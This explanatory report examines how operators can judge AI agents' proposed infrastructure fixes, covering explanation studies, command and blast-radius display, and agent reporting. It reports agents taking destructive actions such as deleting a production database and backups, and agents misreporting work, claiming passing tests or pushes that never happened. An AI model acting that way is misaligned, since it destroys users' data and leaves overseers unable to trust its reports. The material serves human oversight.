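Every wrong answer in the mazes also came with a visibly broken route, which most explanations don't have. The researchers built the mazes that way, and they could change the colour after a wall because they knew where the walls were. An agent that has misdiagnosed the cache hasn't identified the wrong step in its reasoning, so it can't highlight that step, and every sentence it writes may be true. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says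 that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take substantially less work to check than doing the task by hand, and suggests that they may need to build some.

The participants weren't handling an emergency either. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that someone had validated the tool. On-call engineers might well ask for the same evidence, for the same reason.

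### Explanations that let the reader verify

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation helps to the extent that the reader can use it to verify the AI's recommendation. By "helps" they mean that it produces complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 showed no complementary performance, and in the other three, people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern is very neat, perhaps because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification. For example, two of the studies asked multiple-choice questions about long texts, but the table counts only one as allowing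 verification. One study used fixed arguments and the other let people question the AI, which may well be why they were classified differently, but a fairer test would have someone rate the explanations without knowing the results.

Two explanations can have the same format and still differ in whether people can verify them. Fok and Weld compare two that both highlight parts of a text. In one, the AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that states this, which settles the question. In the other, the AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. But the reviewer later calls the film terrible, and a person has to read the whole review to find that out. Similarly, the agent's remark that memory has climbed on all 12 cache nodes is true but does not show that its diagnosis is correct.

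Even a good check may be able to confirm an answer but not rule it out. If someone claims that a maze has an exit and draws a route through a wall, the reader knows the route is wrong, but not whether the maze has an exit. An approver who finds a false step in the agent's argument that there is a leak has reason to doubt the diagnosis, but the cache could still be at fault. Fok and Weld warn that people may reject a right answer because its explanation is wrong. Someone who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch.

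Even when explanations let people see perfectly when an AI is right, their final accuracy still depends heavily on how well they do without it. Suppose the AI is right only 10% of the time. With perfect use of its advice, someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82%, and someone who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%.

Comparative claims are harder to check. Fok and Weld describe a maze with three exits in which the AI has to find the nearest one. They predict that showing the shortest route to each exit would help the reader check the AI's answer, but showing only the route to its chosen exit would not, because the reader couldn't tell whether another exit was nearer. Nobody had tested this prediction when they wrote. "A leak is the most likely cause" is also a comparison, so evidence about the cache alone can't establish it.

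Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to how the AI reached its answer matters less than whether the reader can verify that answer. So even if the agent made up its reasons after choosing the restart, they are useful if they lead the approver to a graph that shows whether the restart is the right fix.

### When nobody can verify the answer

Some questions have answers that a reader cannot verify at the time. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical details, one of whom later repays while the other defaults. No explanation based on those details could show which recommendation was right. Their theory predicts that explanations will not help with such questions. That fits Marusich and colleagues' experiment, in which a short table of facts was not enough to determine a stranger's income and explanations did not measurably improve accuracy.

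The dermatologists who did slightly better with explanations are harder for Fok and Weld's theory to account for, because doctors cannot confirm a melanoma from a photograph. Fok and Weld could reply that a specialist can at least check whether the features the AI names are present, and they do describe verifiability as a spectrum. But if verifiability is a matter of degree, almost any result can fit the theory unless someone first measures how checkable each explanation is.

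An approver can check only part of a proposed fix. Telemetry can confirm or contradict much of the diagnosis, but it can't show in advance whether a restart will bring checkout back. The approver also needs enough knowledge to recognise a good argument. Someone who doesn't know that caches can normally use a lot of memory could confirm that memory is high and become more convinced of a leak.

Giving people the facts of the task may help more than giving them a reason. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) analysed data from 180 people who made decisions with an imperfect automated adviser. Each person saw information about the situation that the adviser had used, a one-sentence explanation of its choice, both, or neither. The information and the explanation led to equal agreement on final decisions,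 but people who saw the information over-relied on the adviser less and could better identify the conditions in which it made mistakes. The evidence is only moderately strong because the groups with the information alone and with neither came from earlier experiments, so people were not randomly assigned across all four groups.

### Did reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

The best evidence for showing a language model's reasoning comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans. They typed their diagnoses without a list of options or an upper time limit. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a short answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis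 with step-by-step reasoning.

The radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (p = 0.001) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (p = 0.040). Neither the short answer nor the ranked list significantly improved accuracy over working without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helped the radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. LMU Klinikum (2026), the hospital where several of them work, adds that short answers and "unelaborated lists" can foster misplaced confidence.

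Showing radiologists a full account of the reasoning behind a diagnosis made no visible difference to how often they accepted a mistake. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the full reasoning followed 30.4% of the diagnoses. With the short answer, which often included a brief rationale, they followed 30.6%.

The ranked list did far worse, at 80.0%. GPT-4 gave a short justification for each diagnosis in the lists, which averaged about 209 words and were the longest of the three formats. This comparison therefore shows that step-by-step reasoning led to fewer accepted mistakes than a list with reasons attached, but it doesn't show an advantage over a short answer.

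Where did the 7.2 points come from, then? GPT-4 was itself more accurate when it reasoned step by step, with 16 of the 20 cases right against 15 for the short answer. The paper gives percentages for how often people followed the advice, and only one set of counts fits those percentages and the group sizes:

| | Short answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses followed | 320 of 360 (89%) | 340 of 368 (92%) |
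| Wrong diagnoses followed | 34 of 120 (28%) | 28 of 92 (30%) |
| Discrimination, d′ | about 1.79 | about 1.95 |
| Readiness to follow, c | about −0.32 | about −0.46 |

Right answers that agreed with GPT-4 made up 73.9% of all answers in the reasoning group and 66.7% in the short-answer group. The difference is 7.2 points, which is the whole advantage. About 4.4 of those points come from GPT-4 getting one more case right, and about 2.8 from radiologists following right diagnoses more often. Correcting GPT-4's errors added about the same to each group's score. (The reasoning group had four errors to correct and the short-answer group had five, so it may have been slightly better at correcting each one.)

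The small rise in d′ could easily be chance, since its standard error is at least 0.2. How often the radiologists followed GPT-4 also suggests that they didn't use its reasoning as a check. When its diagnosis was right, they followed it 94.0% of the time if the reasoning contained an error and 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was sound. If they had been judging the diagnosis by the reasoning, they should have followed it less often when the reasoning contained an error.

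Spitzer and colleagues anticipated the objection about the model's accuracy and ran two checks. The first was a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct in each case. The odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high for radiologists who saw the reasoning as for those who saw the short answer (p = 0.016). This suggests that the model's accuracy does not explain the whole difference. But the regression does not show whether the radiologists did better because they followed correct advice more often or because they caught more errors.

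For the second check, they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally correct in every format, which was eight of the 20, judging by the percentages. Accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the short answer, 94.0% with reasoning and 95.8% with the ranked list. The reasoning had no significant effect. The researchers note that this check removes the cases where AI support made the most difference. It is also a weak test of catching errors, because with accuracy that high, GPT-4 must have been right in nearly all the remaining cases.

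The advantage over the short answer remained in other checks but was weaker. It was significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.081) after controlling for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, and it shrank to 2.5 points after controlling for decision time and the length of the advice and answers. The two groups had 23 and 24 people, so a few unusually skilled radiologists could also have affected the result.

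The reasoning seems to have helped radiologists accept good advice without making them much more likely to accept bad advice, which is a better result than lay people had in the dermatology study. But GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so the result doesn't contradict Fok and Weld, whose claim is about teams that outperform both the human and the AI. Approving correct fixes more often also wouldn't be enough, because the approval step exists to stop wrong ones.

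In a chest imaging study published in *Radiology* in August 2026, better rationales made readers reject fewer correct suggestions but accept more incorrect ones, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Expertise gave readers some protection.

### Writing an explanation for a fix

The agent could justify restarting the cache with one sentence: "Memory pressure is causing the slowdown." An engineer can agree or disagree with this, but there is no graph of memory pressure causing something. A checkable version of the same argument would break it into steps, each with a link to the data:

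1. Checkout response times began to rise at 14:10 (graph of checkout response times, 14:00 to 14:12).
2. Memory use has climbed on all 12 cache nodes since the morning (graph of memory use by node).
3. The cache has been slower to answer since 14:10, which is how a memory problem there would slow checkout (graph of cache response times, 14:00 to 14:12).

The first two steps are true, but the third is false because the cache is healthy and its response times are flat. An approver who opens the response-time graph has, within seconds, a good reason to refuse the restart without finding the real fault. Better still, an agent that has to supply the third link may look at the graph itself and drop the diagnosis. But it might instead leave the step out, so the designer can't let the agent choose only evidence that supports its case.

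None of the experiments compared these two kinds of explanation for infrastructure fixes, so the following rules are partly inference.

- **Say where to look in every step.** Name the measurement, the machines and the time range, and have the link open exactly that view. This has the best experimental support, because the maze studies found that a route people could see at a glance reduced over-reliance and written directions did not. That a linked graph will work like a highlighted route is an inference.
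- **Connect the supposed cause to the symptom.** High memory and a slow checkout can both be real and unrelated. The explanation should include the step that joins them and describe what the approver would see if it were false. This follows from Fok and Weld's argument about plausible but wrong explanations, and none of these experiments tested it directly.
- **Have a separate program mark steps that don't match the telemetry.** The agent can't be relied on to flag its own mistakes. A simple program could compare each value it quotes with the recorded one and highlight any mismatch, much as the maze route changed colour after a wall. The evidence is the exploratory result from 15 people, and such a program would catch a false number but not a bad inference from true ones.
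- **State the assumption behind each inference.** "Memory is climbing, and a healthy cache would not do this" gives an engineer who knows caches something to object to. "Memory is climbing, which suggests a leak" hides the same assumption. This is inference too, and it will not help an engineer who doesn't know how the cache normally behaves.
- **Leave out sentences that the approver can't check.** In several of the experiments on narrative explanations, prose made people readier to follow wrong advice, although the radiologists' results show that this doesn't always happen to a measurable degree. If checking the remaining steps would take as long as a fresh diagnosis, the cost-benefit account predicts that approvers will skip them, and the agent should find a shorter test or leave the explanation out.

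## Stating the exact change and its blast radius

The effect of approving a fix depends on the exact command the agent will run and on everything that uses the machines it touches. An engineer can check every step of the agent's argument that there is a memory leak and still not know either of these.

### The operation that will run

The agent might describe its 14:12 proposal as "restart the cache to free memory". Several quite different operations fit that sentence. The agent could restart three nodes at a time or all 12 together, and it could do so on the live cache or on a copy that the shop keeps for testing. The differences lie in the command's arguments, the values after its name that control what it does:

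`restart-nodes --group cache-live --batch 3 --wait 60s`

With `--batch 12`, the command would empty the whole cache at once, and the agent's sentence would still be accurate.

A paraphrase also comes from the model that chose the change, so it may repeat the model's mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of AI coding agents misusing files on people's computers. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, because an unquoted tilde stands for that directory. The paraphrase "Delete the file named ~" would have accurately described what the agent meant to do, but it would not have shown the error. Users can't count on the agent to notice afterwards, either. In 68% of the harmful cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and one agent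 reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants approved 43.3% of unsafe actions when the screen showed the exact arguments and 55.0% when it didn't. The paper argues that the approval screen should take the action from a trusted record of the agent's calls, and that the system should check again if the arguments change after the review. Without that second check, an engineer could approve batches of three and get a batch of 12.

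The person approving a fix may need to see more than the literal command. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. In 80 of them, the action was approved automatically, typically because the user had told the agent to stop asking. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. Another prompt showed a dense script of several commands that only replaced one word in one file.

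These counts don't show how often prompts fail, because people post about disasters and not about uneventful approvals. The reports also concern developers' own machines more than production systems. A clearer prompt could have helped directly in at most 31 cases, since people who have turned prompts off won't see it. It might also help indirectly, because Zhong and colleagues think that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

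For the cache, the main line could read "Restart the live cache: 12 nodes, three at a time, 60 seconds apart", with the literal command underneath. A program should build that line from the command itself so the agent can't reword it.

### What diffs and plans leave out

Engineers can already see an exact change in a configuration diff, which lists the lines the change would remove from a settings file and the lines it would add. If the agent proposed doubling the cache's memory limit, the diff would show the old and new limits, and an engineer could read it in a second or two. It wouldn't show which machines use the file, whether they have to restart to pick up the new limit, or which services the change would affect.

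Some changes have no diff. Restarting the cache, the wrong proposal in this incident, edits no settings, so its diff would be empty. The diff for the rollback might be a single line with a version number, but the rollback would remove everything that went out at 14:02. A useful display would list those changes too.

An infrastructure plan covers more than a configuration diff. Terraform, a widely used program, creates and changes cloud infrastructure to match a written description, and records the resources it manages in a state file. Before making changes, it can produce a plan that lists every resource it would create, alter or destroy, with totals. The plan also marks resources that Terraform would have to destroy and rebuild because a setting can't be changed in place. Someone reading only the configuration diff could easily miss these replacements.

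But a plan can be badly wrong if the state file is wrong. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to deploy a new website in February 2026. He had changed laptops and left the state file on the old one, so the plan listed about a hundred resources to create when he expected five or six. He saw that something was wrong and stopped the agent, but it had already created some of them.

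The agent then started deleting the duplicates. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied over an archive with the old state file, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing. The agent suggested `terraform destroy`, which removes everything listed in the state file, saying this would be cleaner than deleting things one by one. "That looked logical", Grigorev writes, and he didn't stop it. But the state file now described the live course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, network and servers. Amazon's support staff needed about 24 hours to recover the data.

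This may be the closest documented case of a person approving an AI agent's destructive infrastructure command, but it wasn't a formal approval. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, refers to "the command he approved", yet he was running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts. He went along with a sensible-sounding sentence in a conversation. A plan for the destroy command would have listed the production database, and he would very likely have recognised it. (A display could not have helped in the deletion of PocketOS's production database in April 2026, because the agent acted on its own, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).)

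When Amazon's service deleted the database, it also deleted the nightly backups, which Grigorev hadn't known would happen. Even a correct plan would probably have left out this serious loss, because a plan lists only the resources that Terraform manages, and these backups were a by-product of the database.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that sets an agent's changes aside and lists what its commands created, altered or deleted, so the user can judge the effects instead of the commands before keeping or discarding them. This works because the file changes affect nothing else until the user commits them. A cache restart affects the shop immediately, so the approver has to rely on a forecast.

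### The line missing from Atlassian's deletion script

A person can read every argument in a command and still miss what it refers to. In April 2022, an outage cut off 775 customers of Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking program Jira. According to the company's review (Atlassian, 2022), it had wanted to remove an outdated app called Insight from customers' sites, where a site holds all the Atlassian products a customer uses. One team mistakenly sent another the identifiers of whole sites instead of the apps on them. The deletion interface accepted both kinds of identifier and gave no warning about which kind it had received.

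Other engineers reviewed which interface the script called and how, but they didn't check what the identifiers referred to. A run in the test environment couldn't reveal the mistake, because the identifiers didn't exist there. The first production run worked on all 30 sites because its identifiers dated from before the mix-up and were correct. The next run deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes.

One line on a proposal would have exposed the mistake:

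> Deletes 883 entire customer sites, with every product on them. Deletes 0 copies of the Insight app.

It would have helped to show what kind of thing each identifier stood for, which a program could have looked up in the production system before the run. The exact command wouldn't have been enough, since the engineers reviewed a script that contained the wrong identifiers. The total probably wouldn't have worried anyone either, because a team that wants to remove an app from 883 sites expects 883 deletions.

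This warning requires only a general rule that a proposal names each target's type and contents, so nobody at Atlassian would have had to foresee the problem with identifiers. The same rule would cover a case in TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, which relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. An AI agent was clearing out a test copy of a developer's files. The copy contained 614 folders that were pointers to the live files, and the agent followed them and deleted 48,218 live files. A list of the folders' names would have looked harmless unless it also showed where each one pointed.

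### Building up the blast radius

The blast radius includes the resources the command changes and everything that depends on them, so it is easiest to work out in stages, starting with the changed resources. The table shows these stages for both possible fixes, assuming the shop's product pages, search and checkout all read the cache.

| | Restart the cache (wrong) | Roll back the 14:02 release (right) |
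|---|---|---|
| Resources changed | 12 cache nodes | The checkout software on every checkout server |
| Services that depend on them | Product pages, search and checkout | Order and payment steps that go through checkout |
| Users and data affected | Everyone browsing or buying; the cache holds copies, so the originals are safe | People who are paying; existing orders stay in the database |
| How much at once | Three of 12 nodes, so a quarter of the cached entries | One checkout server in ten |
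| What nobody can undo | The loss of the entries, which come back only as new requests refill the cache | Very little, since engineers can release the new version again |

An engineer focused on checkout may not remember that search reads the same cache. Search and product pages are working at 14:12, so restarting the cache to fix checkout would put two healthy services at risk. The restart would also add load to the database, which isn't on the list of dependent services because it doesn't depend on the cache.

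The entry about data also depends on the cache holding only copies of data stored elsewhere. Some shops keep customers' baskets only in the cache to save time. If this one does, restarting a node would empty some baskets, with no original to restore them from. In the proposal, the agent should either confirm that the cache holds only copies or say that nobody has checked.

"A quarter at once" is correct for the first batch if the entries are spread evenly and each is on only one node, but the share can grow with later batches. If each batch restarts in about a minute, a node takes 20 minutes to refill, and the agent waits 60 seconds between batches, all 12 nodes would restart within about ten minutes and most of the cache would be empty at the same time. To keep the loss near a quarter, the agent would have to wait about 20 minutes between batches, and the whole restart would take more than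 an hour. An approver who sees only "three at a time" will probably assume that the loss stays near a quarter, so the line should also give the largest share of the cache that will be empty at any one moment.

### What can be undone, and how fast

An engineer can't undo a node's restart but can stop after the first batch, when nine nodes are still full. The agent could write in the proposal: "You can stop after any batch. Lost entries take about 20 minutes to refill." This is more useful than the word "irreversible", which would apply equally to deleting the orders database.

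The approver needs to know how long it would take to undo a change of this size, and whether anyone has ever tried. Saying only that "backups exist" would have been true before both of the large deletions above, but falsely reassuring. Grigorev's backups were deleted along with the database they were meant to protect. Atlassian's backups worked, and no customer lost more than five minutes of data, but some waited 14 days for restoration. The company had prepared to restore one site at a time, not hundreds of sites with all their products, and its first method took about 70 steps.

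In the file-system study, 40% of the harmful cases with a known outcome involved some permanent loss, and another 29% took substantial work to repair. Public reports probably overstate both shares, because people have less reason to write about a mistake they fixed in a minute.

Making an operation safer is sometimes better than describing it. Atlassian (2022) said in a November 2022 update that it had cut the number of services able to delete anything and would add a control to delay site deletions. With a delay, someone can notice a wrong approval and cancel the deletion, so mistakes at the approval screen do less harm.

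### A list, a count, a worst case or a score

A real service can have dozens of dependents, so a designer has to condense the blast radius somehow.

| Form | For the cache restart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List | Product pages, search, checkout | Too long to read when a change touches a lot |
| Count | 12 nodes, three services | Hides which ones |
| Worst case | All three services slow until the cache refills | Gives no idea of how likely this is |
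| Single score | 0.8, or "high" | Hides what would break |

A count of affected resources may mean very little to an approver who doesn't know roughly what it should be. Grigorev noticed the bad plan because he expected about half a dozen resources and saw a hundred. *EA-Ops* (2026) describes a program that calculates which parts of an organisation's systems a change would reach. In ten test changes to one modelled service, it found 48 or 49 affected elements every time, because the number reflected how connected the service was. An approver who saw "49 elements affected" on every proposal would soon stop reading the count.

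Stating the worst case has a similar problem. For most restarts, the worst case is an outage that probably won't happen, and if every routine proposal includes a warning about a total outage, approvers will presumably learn to skip it. Stating the worst case would have been enough for Atlassian's deletion because it was also the expected result.

A score is the quickest form to read, and it hides the most. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, give a formula for one. Their system, GuardedAct, simulates an agent's proposed repair on a replica before deciding whether a person needs to see it. The blast radius of an action a is:

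B(a) = sum over services s of w(s) × p(s | a)

The sum covers services within three links of the target on the dependency map. The weight w(s) is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the fraction of the simulated period, one minute by default, during which the service is degraded. A service is degraded if its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before or its error rate has risen by more than five percentage points.

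Suppose product pages have a weight of 1.0 and are degraded for half of the minute, search has a weight of 0.5 and is degraded for 40% of it, and checkout has a weight of 0.2 and is degraded for half. The blast radius is (1.0 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. Checkout contributes least because only a few visitors are paying at any moment, even though it brings in the money. GuardedAct labels a score "high" if it falls in roughly the top third of scores from 50 past incidents, regardless of how much harm those incidents did.

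GuardedAct then combines the blast radius with a reversibility score r for the type of action, which is 0.90 for rolling back a configuration and 0.10 for a restart:

Rollback confidence = 1 − (B / largest B among the agent's candidate actions) × (1 − r)

By default, the action runs without human review if the result is at least 0.6. If the restart is the only action the agent has considered, the result is 1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.10, and a person reviews it. If the agent has also considered an action three times as disruptive, with a blast radius of 2.4, the result for the same restart is 1 − ⅓ × 0.9 = 0.70, and it runs without review.

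The formula also gives full confidence to any action that degrades nothing during the simulated minute, even an irreversible one such as deleting old backups. GuardedAct can't delete anything, so this did no damage in its tests, but it would be a serious gap for a team that copied the formula for a wider range of actions. The tests deliberately introduced faults into a demonstration social network. Repairs under GuardedAct harmed 5.2% of the previously healthy services, compared with 25.6% when a language model's repairs ran unchecked. GuardedAct referred 35% of actions for human review, but Cai and colleagues didn't test how well people judge them.

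The largest published use of a risk score for changes also bypasses the approver's judgment. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which code changes can go in without a human reviewer. One of its checks uses Meta's Diff Risk Score, a model's estimate of how likely a code change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. By default, a change written by a person must be among the safest 5% to pass, while a change from a trusted automated source must be among the safest 50%. Changes from either source must also pass fixed rules and a review by a language model.

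RADAR has put through more than 331,000 changes. The changes it reviews cause incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reverse them a third as often. But RADAR takes only changes that already look safe, so both rates should be lower even if its reviews caught nothing, and Adams and colleagues don't claim that RADAR caused the difference. RADAR also uses the score to decide whether a person reviews a change at all, so its results don't show whether reviewers make better decisions after seeing the score.

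An operations team could use a score in the same way, to choose which proposals need a person's approval. The approver should then see the details behind the score: the names of the most important affected services, a count of the rest next to the number the approver would expect, and the line about undoing the change.

### When the map is incomplete

Every form of blast radius depends on a map of which services use which, and an incomplete map can make the radius look smaller than it is, but not larger. If the shop's map doesn't record that search reads the cache, search drops out of the list, the count falls from three services to two, and the score falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes a complete map, which a fast-changing system may not have.

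What a map misses depends on how the team draws it. A build graph records which programs each piece of source code goes into. *FIRE* (2026), a paper about testing changes on production-connected systems, points out that this graph shows the declared reach of a code change. But a settings change can alter how a running service behaves without touching anything in the graph, so a tool that used only the build graph would find that the change affected nothing. Maps drawn from telemetry leave out whatever didn't run during the recording. For example, a map drawn from last week's traffic can miss a report that reads the cache once a month.

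An approver can't tell whether an empty list means that nothing depends on what is being changed or that nobody checked. Hossain and colleagues handle a similar problem with a monitor that labels each action "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It uses "unknown" when evidence is missing, and in the cautious configuration they tested, the system blocks those actions as well as violations.

For the cache, the agent could state where its list of services came from and what the list leaves out, as in "This list comes from seven days of request records and doesn't include monthly jobs." Better still, a program could compare the list with the connections the cache reports. "Two of 41 connections come from programs that aren't on the list" gives the engineer something specific to look into. A general warning that the list may be incomplete would apply to every proposal, so it wouldn't help the engineer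 judge this one.

### Does showing the blast radius improve decisions?

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of showing an approver the blast radius. Hossain and colleagues compared prompts that differed in other information, and none added only the list of affected services. The benefit is therefore inferred, mainly from cases like Atlassian's, in which people approved a change without knowing how far it reached. These cases are a biased sample because companies write reviews of changes whose reach surprised them, but not of approvals that the list wouldn't have altered.

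The extra line could even make some decisions worse. If the agent proposed restarting a single cache node, the blast radius would be small, and an engineer might wrongly approve the restart because so little could go wrong. Checkout would then stay slow while everyone waited to see whether the restart had helped. A small blast radius is a reason to worry less about harm, but it isn't evidence of a memory leak. Cai and colleagues warn of the same weakness in their own system, where a repair aimed at the wrong service can look safe in the simulation and run automatically.

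## Choosing the evidence for the diagnosis

Restarting the cache is the right fix only if the cache is slowing checkout. The agent can support that diagnosis with evidence, meaning telemetry the approver can open, such as a graph of database response times from 13:00 to 14:12. It can also give its own account, such as "I checked the database and it looks healthy," but then the approver has to take the agent's word for it.

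Even a simple account can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who used a web-browsing agent to order a pizza and two side dishes. The agent logged that it had added three items to the basket, and the person believed it, but the browser showed only two.

### What agents leave out of their reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's work appears in its final report, using 5,851 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. The software around the agent logs every action, such as reading a file or running a command, so the researchers could compare the report with a record the agent hadn't written. In the 5,115 sessions with both a report and logged actions, the report referred to an average of 9.4% of the actions.

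A report has to be shorter than the log. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. But the reports were a poor guide to the work they left out. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

In 2,327 sessions the agent had also stated a plan. When it kept to the plan, its report tended to follow what it had done. The further it departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead (a correlation of 0.55). The comparison covers only the order of six broad types of action, so it doesn't show that the reports were false. But an operations agent that planned to check the database and spent its two minutes on the cache's memory graphs could plausibly report that it had checked the database.

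Some agents reported work they had not done. One reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running them. Another said it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no push. A language model that checked the agents' claims against the logs judged 35.3% of them unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from that figure, because the model agreed with a human coder on only 56% of a sample of 99 claims.

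These were coding sessions, mostly with one product, and operations agents may report differently. The researchers suggest linking each claimed outcome to the action that verified it and marking any claim that has no such action, which would suit both kinds of agent. An approver who clicked on "The database is healthy" would then see the agent's database query, or a mark showing that the agent never ran one.

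### How engineers narrow down a fault

An approver needs the evidence that would let an engineer find the cause unaided. For *Agentic Memory Enhanced Recursive Reasoning for Root Cause Localization in Microservices*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026) drafted a description of how engineers find causes, then interviewed 22 developers and site reliability engineers, who corrected it from their own experience. Because the participants were reacting to a draft, the interviews show only that practitioners recognise the description, and they might not have given it unprompted.

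Engineers start with a failing request and its trace, which records the services that handled the request and the time each one took. If a service looks abnormal, they examine the services it calls, and so on until they find where the problem begins. They then check the machines the services run on and other alerts from the same period. Finally, they compare the remaining possible causes using measurements and logs, and choose the one that changed earliest or most.

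Zhang and colleagues work through a case in which a request to a shop's front end timed out. The request had used three services, for baskets, currencies and recommendations, and only the recommendation service was slow. The fault could have been in one copy of that service, the whole service, or the machine it ran on. The machine's measurements were steady, which ruled it out. Logs from two copies pointed to the service, so a single bad copy couldn't explain the fault. The cause was corrupted network traffic in the recommendation service.

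The fault can lie outside the component that changed most, though. *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026) describes a service that calls another several times in a row for each request, so small delays add up. If every database query takes 5 milliseconds longer and checkout makes 20 of them in sequence, checkout slows by 100 milliseconds and may look more like the source of the problem. The earliest change is often a better clue, provided the measurements are frequent enough. A graph with one point every ten minutes couldn't show whether the database or checkout slowed first.

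Zhang and colleagues' description doesn't mention recent changes, but Google's agents query records of them when an alert fires, and those records show the cause of the cache incident. The approver should therefore be able to check at least the following.

| Question | What to open | What it shows at 14:12 |
|---|---|---|
| Did anything change just before the fault? | Recent releases, marked on a graph of database and checkout response times | Release at 14:02, database slows at 14:03, checkout slows at 14:10 |
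| Where does the fault start? | The trace of one slow checkout request | The cache answers at its usual speed, and one database query takes most of the time |
| What did the agent rule out, and how? | The queries it ran for each rejected cause | Nothing about the database or the release |

A list of rejected causes can contain the right one. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) examined 100 failed diagnoses by a basic agent. In 35, the agent included the true cause in its final answer but ranked it below another. In eight, the agent found explicit evidence for the true cause and then dropped it. In the other 57, the agent stopped before reaching the true cause, so a list of rejected causes wouldn't have helped unless the approver could also see what the agent hadn't examined.

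### True facts that all favour the leak

Suppose the agent attaches a graph to every statement in its case for a memory leak: memory has climbed on all 12 cache nodes since the morning, four nodes are close to their limit, and a leak would produce this pattern. The approver opens each graph and finds that the agent is right.

The agent chose to report memory use only "since the morning", leaving out that it had been rising for days before checkout slowed. On a graph that started last week, today's climb would look routine. The agent also hasn't mentioned that database response times jumped at 14:03, a minute after the release. A leak that had been building all week doesn't explain why the database slowed so suddenly.

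The agent can leave out evidence without meaning to hide it. Once it has settled on the cache as the cause, its next queries are about the cache, and it cites what they return. The approver can't discover the omission by checking the citations, because they are all accurate. A participant in one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies made this complaint about web agents: "We can only validate by the path they go through".

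The fact the agent left out is much stronger evidence than the one it cited. A fact supports the leak diagnosis to the extent that it is more likely with a leak than with a bad release. Suppose high memory has a 90% chance of appearing if the cache is leaking and a 60% chance if the release is at fault. An engineer who initially thought the two causes equally likely would then put the probability of a leak at 60%. Suppose also that the database had a 2% chance of slowing within a minute of the release if the cache was at fault, and an 80% chance if the release was. If the two facts are independent given the cause, adding the second lowers the probability of a leak to about 4%. These probabilities are invented, but their order of magnitude is reasonable.

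Selection also makes the facts that the agent does cite weaker evidence. A large system has thousands of graphs, and at any time some will look consistent with a leak. If the agent would have found three supporting graphs whether or not the cache was leaking, the approver learns very little from seeing them.

### Right answers from incomplete reasoning

In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) show how often agents investigate this way. They ran ten combinations of agent and language model on the same 500 faults in a test system, a total of 5,000 runs, and compared the agents' reasoning with the path each fault actually took between services. They also classified by hand the mistakes in all 154 wrong diagnoses that one agent made, 50 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 with Qwen 3.5 Plus. The table gives the share of these wrong diagnoses that contained each of five mistakes.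 A diagnosis could contain several.

| Mistake | Sonnet | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Never compared the incident with a healthy period before it | 26% | 52% |
| Never tested a claimed link between two services | 54% | 68% |
| Read missing or flat data as a sign of health | 30% | 44% |
| Took the loudest anomaly for the cause | 42% | 33% |
| Kept an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence | 28% | 35% |

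The cache diagnosis would belong in the first row.

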